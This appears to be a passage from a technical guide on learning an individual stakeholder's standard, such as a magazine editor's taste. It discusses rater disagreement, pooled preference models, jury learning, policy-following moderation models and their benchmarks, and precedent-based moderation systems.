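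Disagreement between models also helped locate difficult texts. Two of the 13 models, picked at random, would disagree on roughly 8% of the texts that the humans labeled unanimously and roughly 25% of those on which the humans split. A magazine could therefore have several models apply its guide, then ask the editors about the essays on which the models disagree. This should help find vague rules, but it can't reveal an editor's private dislike if none of the models has information about it.

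### What a majority vote discards

Once mistakes and vague rules have been fixed, the usual next step is to label each essay with the majority's verdict. Suppose three of five editors always reject essays written in the second person, the other two always accept them, and only three editors read each essay. A second-person essay passes if its panel includes both editors who accept them, and a nearly identical essay with any other panel fails. Each editor is consistent, but the majority labels look random, and a model trained on them has to learn from that noise. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same problem in hate speech data, where different people label different posts.

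Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a classifier of toxic comments scored 0.95 against the majority's labels but 0.73 against everyone's labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

A vote also does not record how strongly each person feels. Suppose the three people at the magazine compare drafts A and B, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section.

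| Rater | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | +2 | 88.1% |
| Deputy | +2 | 88.1% |
| Publisher | −6 | 0.2% |
| Average | −0.67 | 58.8% |

If all three make many comparisons and the magazine pools them, A wins about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on the pool will score A about 0.36 above B, because σ(0.36) is about 0.59. But the average of the three people's own scores is 0.67 higher for B. The publisher's strong dislike of A has little effect on the pooled result because the publisher's chance of choosing A is already 0.2% and can't fall much further. Even if the publisher's score difference were −60, A would still win about 59% of the pooled comparisons.

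### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose that at another magazine each of the three people scores A 0.36 above B. Their pooled comparisons also favour A by 59% to 41%, but here the average score favours A. Nobody who sees only the pooled results can tell the two magazines apart, however many comparisons they collect.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues proved this in general in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). If there are at least two options and two types of rater, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from comparisons that carry no information about who made them. They assume that raters of the same type score the options identically, that each comparison comes from a randomly drawn rater, and that the same continuous function, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, turns score differences into probabilities of choice for all types.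 The result still allows a model to learn which draft a randomly chosen rater will probably prefer, and a magazine may not want the ranking by average score anyway.

The argument for averaging depends on what the scores measure. In this formula, a difference of −6 means that the publisher picks B about 400 times for every time she picks A. Her choice may be that predictable because she cares intensely, or because she has a mild but very steady preference. Treating her 6 points as three times the editor's 2 assumes that predictability measures strength of feeling equally well in both people.

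Another drawback of pooled training is that its ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. With enough data, it ranks each option by how often a random rater prefers it to a random alternative, a measure known as the Borda count. In one three-option example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the third option's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. They also estimated scores for 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 20% of them.

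Pooling can also favour bland compromises. Suppose one rater loves long summaries, another loves short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but medium ones win the pooled comparisons even though nobody likes them much.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons still agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and one trained only on comparisons where all three types agreed reached 93.9%. Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person, even without knowing who, allows a partial correction. Training a reward model for each type of rater and averaging their scores allows a more complete one.

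### Predicting each person's verdict

One way to predict each rater's verdict is to give each rater a separate output head. A shared neural network turns the essay into a list of numbers, and each head, a small final layer, turns those numbers into one person's verdict. Everybody's labels train the shared network, but only the deputy's labels train the deputy's head. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on one hate speech task and six tasks of detecting emotions in Reddit posts. A majority vote of the predicted verdicts matched or beat a model trained on majority labels in all seven. The spread of the predicted verdicts also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty, so it could help show which cases need a human.

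Those results cover only predictions of the group's verdict, so they don't show how well each head captured its own rater. The hate speech raters had also labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, far more than most editors could. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this burden by grouping raters who tend to agree and training for each group instead of each person. This beat both majority labels and individual models, with less computation. Grouping would make more sense for a forum with 200 moderators than for a magazine with three editors.

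Learned rater embeddings are another way to cope with scarce labels. The model represents each rater by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one network combines it with the representation of the text. Raters who judge alike get similar embeddings, so the model can fill gaps in one rater's record from the records of others. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that embeddings can handle thousands of raters with few labels each, a case that separate heads handle poorly.

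Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts each person's rating, borrowing from the software that recommends films. They used data from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated the toxicity of about 20 social media comments on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model that made one prediction for everybody missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding facts such as the rater's gender, race and politics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. The error fell most for groups whose ratings the standard model predicted poorly. For Black raters, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

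Knowing who the rater was improved predictions much more than knowing what groups they belonged to. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how strict each rater is, since earlier work on the same data found that shifting each rater's scores up or down made predictions far more accurate. Neither of the two comparison models included such a shift for each person, so it is unknown how much of the gain, if any, came from learning personal taste.

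### Choosing the jury

Once a model can predict each rater's verdict, somebody has to decide whose verdicts count. In jury learning, the organisation that deploys the model makes this choice openly by filling the seats of a jury of, say, twelve with named people or members of particular groups. If the organisation specifies groups, the system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median jury's result. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently. The seats can depend on the item, so a magazine could give its poetry editor three seats for poems and none for reportage.

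Gordon and colleagues checked the predicted verdicts against 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment. The average error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. Then they asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original pool of raters and changed the outcome for 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that anyone preferred the new decisions. Taking the median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but it can't correct an error the model makes about most of them.

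### Predicting how a group will split

A model can also predict the distribution of labels directly, for example that 60% of the editors would accept an essay. This takes less information about individuals, but it doesn't show who would object. An essay that only the publisher dislikes would get the same prediction as one that only the deputy dislikes.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps models predict disagreement among annotators. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Some of the models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items that seriously divided people, these models beat chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons.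 Longer reasoning rarely helped them. However, prompting ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions for such items in 70% of comparisons.

The type of training seems to matter more than reasoning. In a sample of 40 items, the models trained on checkable answers usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Asking for the percentage directly also worked much better than asking for a verdict ten times and counting the answers.

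None of these methods did well on the contested items. The true share always lay between one third and two thirds, so always answering "50%" would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged across model sizes, the language models were wrong by 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better on emotions. But for preferences between chatbot replies, probably the closest of these tasks to taste, they could barely predict which pairs would divide people. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better.

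### How much experienced judges agree

Academic peer review gives some idea of how much people who judge writing regularly disagree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The 26 results that used kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.17. The other 44 results measured reliability, the share of the variation in marks that reviewers have in common, and averaged 0.34. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, which suggests that small studies with low figures often went unpublished and that even these averages may be too high.

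Grant reviewers do little better at agreeing. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for a single reviewer, although two other studies found higher agreement. Picking reviewers with similar backgrounds may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. They looked at factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and found that most of those linked to disagreement had small effects.

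Peer reviewers assess whether research is sound as well as whether they like it, so these figures don't measure taste alone. Journals also pick some reviewers because they will notice different things, and a magazine may choose a deputy for the same reason. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of a well-chosen panel. Bornmann and colleagues describe an alternative in which a few expert readers judge every grant proposal in their field. With about four readers per proposal, their combined ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to about 0.63 for a single reader. A small, stable team of editors is more like these readers than like a journal's changing reviewers, so its members may agree more often than the kappa of 0.17 suggests.

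### A judge that agrees with itself

Direct evidence on brands is scarce and less encouraging. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their company's system for writing social media posts, using 96 invented tasks for 12 invented brands. A language model scored each post three times from 1 to 5 for consistency with the brand's profile, and two people scored the posts for 24 of the tasks. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.78 among the model's repeated scores and 0, the level of chance, between the two people.

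These reviewers really did disagree, since their scores differed by two points or more 129 times across all the qualities they rated. Kappa can still be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same high score. The reviewers had no joint training, and Zhao and colleagues plan to write clearer criteria, so vague rules may explain much of the disagreement.

The model judge's scores also differed from the humans'. Adding the brand profile to the writing system's instructions raised the judge's average consistency score by 0.16 points. It lowered the humans' average score by 0.06 points, after a third reviewer had settled the large disagreements. The model and the humans disagreed about the direction of the effect in three of the study's four comparisons. These differences were small and statistically inconclusive, and the humans scored only a quarter of the tasks.

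The judge's consistency doesn't show who was right. A program that approves every essay under 2,000 words will give the same verdict each time, and its kappa with itself will be 1, but its verdicts aren't based on the editor's taste. Repeating a judgement averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If a model always mistakes enthusiasm for the brand's voice, all three runs will make that mistake. The only way to find such an error is to compare the model's verdicts with the stakeholder's. Here that was impossible, because the brands were invented and the two reviewers didn't represent a real stakeholder.

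Nakamura and colleagues argue that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model disagrees with it, because careful people often disagree about the same texts. That seems right for political speeches, where no single coder has the authority to define "moral rhetoric". The argument doesn't apply to an editor who makes the final decision, because her judgment is the standard.

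### Who has the last word

The simplest arrangement is to give the head editor the final say, which suits a magazine with a strong personal style or a brand with one creative director. The model then has to predict only one person's approval. Her colleagues' ratings can still help it estimate what most readers like, while her decisions show where she differs. But she has to supply those decisions herself, and her colleagues can't stand in for her when the model is tested.

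A vote suits a community whose members have equal standing, such as a forum whose moderators dispute one another's decisions. It ignores how strongly members feel, which may be an advantage. If the magazine averaged scores instead, the publisher could get her way by giving extreme marks to every essay she disliked. A community that wants a vote should predict the votes of the same group on every item, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who happened to rate similar items.

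If the magazine trains a separate model for each person, it can see who would probably object to an essay, give the publisher a veto over one kind of subject, or later change how it combines the predictions without collecting new ratings. But it still has to choose how to combine them, which Shirali and colleagues regard as more a social and policy question than a technical one. It also needs enough decisions from each person to train that person's model. In the survey data from the previous section, language models recovered only about a tenth of people's personal taste, so a predicted objection from the publisher may be little better than a guess.

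For a small magazine, it is probably best to let the editor decide and train the model on her verdicts, while recording who gave each of the other ratings. The names take almost no space to store, and the magazine would need them if it later wanted a vote or a model of each person. It couldn't recover them from pooled results.

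## Applying a written guide

Once a magazine has decided that the editor's verdict is the one that counts, the easiest way to predict it is to have a language model check each essay against her written guide, because she doesn't have to rate any essays first. But the model may judge the essay by common ideas of good writing instead of by her rules.

### From guide to verdict

A screening program builds a prompt from a task description, the editor's guide, the essay and the answer format. Suppose an essay keeps to the word limit and has no footnotes but ends by urging the reader to "ring your mother while you can". The model compares the essay with each rule, finds that it breaks the ban on addressing the reader as "you", and returns a verdict, the rule and a reason that quotes the sentence that breaks it. The program then puts the essay in the rejected pile.

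Some models return a score instead. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that answers one yes-or-no question about each item, such as whether it promotes violence. The model computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and the program turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = σ(z_yes − z_no)

This is the logistic function from the first section, applied to the difference between the two numbers. Shieldstral counts anything above 0.5 as a "yes", but an editor more worried about wrongly blocking essays than wrongly passing them could raise the cut-off.

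A written reason shows the editor which rule the model supposedly applied, but the reason can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that these models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy they were given. If the model has to copy the rule word for word, a program can catch invented rules by searching the guide for the copied text, but this search can't detect when the model has misapplied a real rule.

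### Models that follow any policy

Most moderation models learn a single policy during training. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025) compared 11 moderation systems and found that only three, including gpt-oss-safeguard, were built to let users supply their own written policy.

A model can ignore a written guide even when every training example includes one. If every training essay with footnotes is labelled "reject", the model can learn to reject footnotes without using the guide. To prevent this, the training data can pair the same item with guides that require opposite verdicts. For example, an essay with footnotes appears once with a guide that bans them, labelled "reject", and once with a guide that requires them, labelled "approve". The essay alone no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use the guide to get both right. Chakrabarti and colleagues call their version Contradictory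 Example Training and report that their model matched or beat frontier models about a hundred times its size in seven areas of harm.

Shieldstral's developers varied the question instead. In one training example, a message encourages someone to set a place on fire while people are asleep. The right answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related harm that the message doesn't involve. On a separate set of categories, the model reached an F1 of 91.3%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high:

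F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These methods mostly teach models to apply clear rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that large platforms write black-and-white policies for front-line reviewers because they don't want those reviewers to use their own discretion. A model trained on such policies may learn to enforce a ban on footnotes without getting better at judging whether an essay is pompous.

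### Getting every rule right

OpenAI tested the two gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once with each text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for a model that OpenAI uses internally. The general-purpose models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%, so the extra training helped.

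A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. If each text came with ten policies and errors were independent, a model with 92.6% accuracy on each policy would get all ten right 46.3% of the time (0.926^10 ≈ 0.463). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on each one is unknown. On two older public datasets, which required only one overall verdict, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%.

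Suppose the editor's guide has 20 rules, and for each rule the model wrongly sees a breach in 2% of the essays that comply. If these errors are independent, about a third of fully compliant essays will fail at least one check (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). Adding rules therefore increases the share of compliant essays that the model wrongly flags, even if every rule is sensible.

Classifiers trained on many labels can still do better, so OpenAI recommends considering one for more complex risks. Reasoning through a policy is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should check. The expense would be minor for a magazine with 1,000 submissions an issue, but significant for a large social network.

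### Bluesky's rules on 4,000 posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ModerationBench, a benchmark made up of four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as needing moderation, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts by verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. The rules mainly concern harm and explicit content, such as threats, self-harm and pornography, so the results are only indirect evidence about taste.

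The models received up to three kinds of guidance: short definitions of the labels (242 words), the reasons behind the policy, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), and detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words). With definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding more guidance roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules accounted for most of the improvement, while the reasons helped less consistently. An editor with an hour to write guidance would therefore probably do better to list exceptions and borderline cases than to state the magazine's values.

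The next table gives precision and then recall for models that received all three kinds of guidance. A flagged post counts as a positive.

| Posts (share the researchers judged unsafe) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Bluesky's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (2.7%) | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.67 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| Labelled by Bluesky (83.7%) | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
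| Similar but unlabelled (34.6%) | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.84 | flagged none |
| Verified organisations (0%) | flagged none | flagged none | flagged none | flagged none | flagged none |

On random posts, F1 was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. But only about 25 of those posts were unsafe, so catching or missing one changes recall by about four percentage points. Bluesky's system caught roughly three of them and flagged no safe posts. Its figures in the second and third rows follow from how the researchers chose the posts, since it had flagged every post in one set and none in the other.

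It is also unclear whose standard the models in the second row were predicting. Bluesky had labelled all of these posts, but the researchers judged 16.3% of them safe. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly two thirds of these disputed posts. Those flags count as errors in the benchmark, although they match the labels of the platform whose rules Gemini was applying. Many of Bluesky's labels come from automated software, so they don't necessarily show what its staff would want either. The detailed rules were also partly a reconstruction, because Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions for its human moderators. The researchers had Claude draft rules from the documentation of an image classifier that Bluesky uses.

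Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the reasons and detailed rules with examples. The models received the label definitions, ten typical posts for each label and ten safe posts. Gemini again did best on random posts, though its F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.59, a difference of about one extra false alarm in 1,000 posts.

Examples changed which mistakes other models made. Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, so it wrongly passed fewer posts and wrongly blocked more. It also took about 6.5 times as long, because it had to process all the example posts and their images. Across ten models, choosing the examples most similar to the post under review raised the share of safe posts wrongly flagged from 13.6% to 28.7%, perhaps because a harmless post then came with many offensive posts that resembled it.

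### Two readings of "rude"

The label closest to a matter of taste was "rude". Its definition covers crude or disrespectful language without a constructive purpose, but a note exempts crude language that isn't an attack on anyone. Gemma and Qwen had the same text, yet Gemma labelled some posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. In those cases, Gemma more often cited the definition and Qwen the exemption. Two of the researchers compared the verdicts and could prefer either model, both or neither. They made the same choice in only 40% of these cases.

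The models gave their citations after their verdicts, so the citations may not show what produced those verdicts. The two models also never cited about 40% of the policy's 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored them.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained for its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this only to 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on. Shieldstral is supposed to adapt to new policies, but it flagged 34% of random posts with a precision of 0.07. The researchers had asked it ten questions about each post and flagged the post if any answer was "yes". If each question independently had a 4% chance of a false "yes", this method would flag about a third of harmless posts. They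 also put the whole policy where the model's training prompts had only a brief task description, which may have hurt its performance.

### The same picture under different rules

ModerationBench is a limited test of whether models use the guide. Most people and most platforms would object to a violent threat, so a model could get many verdicts right by applying widely shared norms. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the right answer flips. For example, a photograph of someone in swimwear breaks a strict policy for families but is allowed under a policy for a lingerie shop. A model that judges only the photograph will give the same answer under both policies and get one of them wrong.

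The PolicyShiftBench benchmark has 2,000 test cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and the image fails if it breaks any of them. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed swimwear, and a program applied the policies to those facts to produce the correct answers. People who tried the task matched these answers 89% of the time.

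The Policy Shift Score is the average share of case pairs that a model gets right. A pair is right only if the model blocks the image under the policy that forbids it and passes it under the policy that allows it. The first two rows below are calculations, not test results.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 |
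| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 is especially misleading for this task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to do better than GPT-5.4 on F1, but it nearly always gives the same answer under both policies. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below chance on the pairs. Random guessing would produce different answers half the time, while a model that relies on its own norms rarely does. Newer models may do better than those in this table.

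Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B on similar pairs. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, they used a penalty that compares the model's score for "block" under the two policies:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | forbidding policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Suppose the required margin m is 1 and the scores are 2.3 and 1.9. The difference is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once the difference reaches 1. Training on the same kind of examples without this penalty gave an F1 of only 59.2, so the comparison mattered more than the extra data.

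On policies it hadn't seen in training, the trained model was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, although it still did better on the pairs. A small model trained this way may therefore be a poor choice for a guide that differs greatly from its training policies.

Reversing a rule is a strong test of whether a model follows an absent stakeholder's guide, because a general idea of what is acceptable can't produce the right answers under both versions. An editor whose guide bans the word "you" for addressing the reader could run this test in an afternoon. She would have the model screen the same 50 essays under her real guide and under one that requires the word to be used. If the model rejected the same essays both times, it wouldn't be applying her rule. The test would only work for rules with a clear opposite, and it wouldn't show whether the model understands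 a vague one.

### Style guides in translation

Translation agencies have to follow rules that are much closer to taste, such as a client's preference for informal address in German or for leaving a product name in English. In *Automated Information Extraction and Template Filling from Client Style Guides*, Graça, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) used GPT-4o to turn one client's style guides for seven languages into instructions for a translation model. The guides were about ten pages long and meant for human translators.

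GPT-4o didn't invent any rules, but a person had to add an average of 12 missing rules to each guide and delete four unnecessary ones. The missing rules were often the client's departures from general conventions. Losing these does the most harm, because a model might follow an ordinary punctuation rule without being told but can't predict a client's unusual preferences. PDFs with columns and tables also lost a substantial part of their content.

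Two translation models then used the corrected instructions to translate product descriptions. Both translated trademarked terms that they should have left unchanged. They also failed to adapt number formats and sometimes used formal German where the client wanted informal. One annotator for each language compared how well the two translations followed the guide. The annotators rated both translations good in 30.6% of comparisons and both bad in 18.4%, and preferred one in the rest. The study didn't include translations made without the guide, so these figures don't show how much it helped.

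### Rules a program can check

A program could have found several of these mistakes without a language model. Given a list of trademarks, it can check that each one appears unchanged in the translation, and it applies the rule the same way every time. It can also check spelling, length and banned terms this way.

Checking logo spacing takes a little more work. Suppose the magazine lets bookshops use its logo on posters, and its guide requires clear space around the logo of at least half the logo's height. An object detector finds that the logo is 80 pixels high, so the poster needs 40 pixels of clear space. The nearest text starts 32 pixels to the right of the logo, so the program rejects the poster and reports that the gap is 8 pixels too small. The rule is a matter of taste, since a crowded logo harms nobody, but a program can check it by measuring. The detector can still miss the logo,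 and someone has to decide whether a faint background pattern counts as clear space.

A program can't check some other rules on its own. A search for "you" will find every essay that addresses the reader, but also dialogue and an essay addressed to a dead brother. It would be better for the program to find candidates and a model to decide which ones break the rule.

*CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way for images in media and advertising. One model reads the policy and chooses tools to gather evidence, such as a face detector or a program that extracts text. Another uses the image and the evidence to give a verdict, the kind of violation and a reason. The researchers tested the system only on harmful content, where its F1 was 0.93 on one dataset and 0.76 on another. One of its tools, a safety model, scored 0.91 by itself on the first dataset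 but at most 0.66 on the second, so the second result is better evidence that combining tools helps.

A company with hundreds of rules also has to find the ones that apply. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system, built at the bank Capital One, that picks the 50 most relevant of 460 requirements for each marketing email and then checks the email against them. The selection step found 89% of the relevant requirements on average, and the checking step can't catch breaches of the ones it missed.

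The best checking model was right 66.5% of the time on artificial examples, half of which contained a violation. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant examples. Emails in the test set had about ten relevant requirements on average, so at that rate almost every compliant email would fail at least one check. The rate might be lower on real emails, because the compliant examples were repaired versions of texts with violations, which probably made them harder to judge. The model also had only 3 billion parameters. The only requirement the researchers quote is about disclosing account fees, which is a legal matter rather than a matter of taste.

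Results differ on whether a model should reason before it answers. Purpura and colleagues' model did better when it wrote out its reasoning first, and none of their models got more than 53.2% right without reasoning, but PolicyShiftGuard-7B did better when it answered without reasoning. A magazine would have to test a model both ways on its own guide.

### Rules that need judgement

Some tasks are harder to check than others, even with detailed instructions. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, asked 13 models to apply written definitions to the sources in 43 news stories. The models were at least 80% accurate on structured details such as a source's name and job title. None got above 56% when they had to find the text explaining why a reporter had included a source. This is difficult partly because that text can appear anywhere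 in a story, but the task also requires judging what counts as a reason.

As an example involving taste, suppose the magazine has a model that drafts replies to contributors, and the guide says the replies should be "warm but not chummy". A writer asks whether her essay has arrived. "It has" isn't warm, and "Yay, it's here, you superstar!" is chummy. "Thank you for sending it. We'll reply by the end of June" is probably fine. A current model should judge all three correctly without help, because most people would agree about them.

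Suppose the writer mentioned in her covering letter that she was worried about her allotment, and the reply ends, "I hope the beans survived the frost." One editor would find this kind and another too familiar. The guide's four words don't determine which editor is right, so a model that gives a confident verdict is relying on what most people would think.

The editor could add a sentence allowing personal remarks on subjects the writer has raised. A screening model could then break the entry into narrower questions. Does the reply thank the writer or acknowledge her situation? Does it use a nickname or slang? If it makes a personal remark, did she raise the subject? These questions are easier to answer consistently than "Is the reply chummy?", and a wrong answer shows which part of the guide needs work. But a reply can pass every check and still sound false, and each check adds a chance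 of blocking a good reply. The editor may also not realize the guide needs the sentence about personal remarks until she sees the reply about the beans, just as the encyclopedia editors in the first section couldn't state some of their rules until they had seen bad answers.

She could also add the reply and her verdict to the guide as an example. The moderation system in *Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and handles policy changes entirely by updating a library of cases, which is closer to learning a standard from past decisions.

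### Requests that the instructions don't cover

Customers sometimes ask an assistant about things that the company deploying it didn't consider when writing its instructions. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should lean towards helping in such cases, within the spirit of the company's instructions. For example, if a company uses Claude to support one software product and a customer asks a general coding question, Claude can usually answer, because the company would probably want it to.

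OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar default, under which a company's customer-service assistant can normally answer a general geography question unless the company has forbidden it. The same reasoning applies to style. If a company asks for formal replies in one area, the model can reasonably infer that the company wants them in related areas. The model should still obey explicit limits strictly and avoid far-fetched guesses about what the company wants.

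Both defaults assume that companies usually want their customers to get help. This is sensible for a coding question, but it can go wrong when the stakeholder has a reason for restraint that isn't in the instructions. Suppose a contributor asks the magazine's assistant to improve the ending of her essay. The instructions cover only deadlines and payment, so the assistant might reasonably help. The editor may be horrified, because she will later have to judge an essay that her own magazine helped to write. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. If the assistant isn't sure, it could decline to edit the essay and suggest that the contributor ask the editor. Neither document gives figures for how often a model's guess matches what the company would have wanted.

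A screening model can't decide what to do with an essay the guide doesn't cover just by defaulting to helpfulness, because it serves the editor and not the writer. Passing the essay is usually safer, since the editor reads everything that passes and can still reject it. But she would then keep receiving essays that end with a moral, even from a model that applied her guide perfectly, because the guide has no rule against them.

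## Learning a standard from past decisions

The magazine editor's guide doesn't mention closing morals, but she has rejected most of the essays that end with one, which shows that she dislikes them. A developer can use her past decisions in three ways: have the system look up similar ones each time it judges a new essay, fine-tune a model on all of them beforehand, or extract explicit criteria from them for a model to apply.

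| | Looking up precedents | Fine-tuning | Extracting criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Past essays with her verdicts | Past essays with her verdicts | Past essays with her verdicts |
| Steps | Find the past essays most like the new one, then show them to a model or let them vote | Adjust the model until its verdicts match hers, then give it the new essay alone | Find features that separate accepted essays from rejected ones, turn them into rules, then check the new essay against the rules |
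| Output | A verdict and the precedents behind it | A verdict and a probability, but no reason | A verdict and the rule behind it |
| If her standard changes | Relabel the affected precedents | Relabel the affected essays and train again | Edit the rules |

Suppose the editor decides to allow closing morals in obituaries. With a library of precedents, she relabels the obituaries she once rejected for having them. With extracted criteria, she adds an exception to one rule. With a fine-tuned model, someone has to relabel the obituaries, retrain the model and check that its other verdicts haven't changed.

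### Letting precedents vote

The easiest way to use precedents is to paste a few into the prompt, although in the ModerationBench tests this made some models much more likely to flag safe posts. In *Case as Judge*, published in November 2026, researchers at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu described CaseLaw, a moderation system that decides by a vote among similar past cases instead of asking a language model for a verdict. A model called NoteCap first reduces each post to a structured summary containing six to eight suspicious passages copied word for word, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, and the system finds the 16 cases in its library with the most similar embeddings. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts as a vote only if the new post reaches that threshold.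 The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human.

In a smaller example for the magazine, the five precedents closest to a new essay have similarities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80, and their thresholds are 0.85, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. The second and fifth are below their thresholds, so the system doesn't count them. If the editor rejected two of the remaining three, the system rejects the new essay, and she can read the two precedents that led to the rejection.

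The researchers tested CaseLaw on 5,000 posts about relations between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The library held another 40,000. Averaged over the four levels, CaseLaw's precision was 84.6% and its recall 83.9%, compared with 77.2% and 76.6% for a fine-tuned language model. The policy then gained four exemptions, such as one for posts about ordinary heartbreak, which changed the correct label for a fifth of all the posts. With an updated library, CaseLaw's precision was 82.9% and its recall 82.8%, while the fine-tuned model fell to about 65% on both.

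The second comparison favours CaseLaw, because its library had the new labels. A rival that used the same library with the old labels fell from about 65% to 54%. *Case as Judge* doesn't mention retraining the fine-tuned model. If the label changes were spread evenly across the posts, about 8,000 library cases needed new labels. On a live platform, moderators would have to find such cases with keyword and similarity searches, and would presumably miss some.

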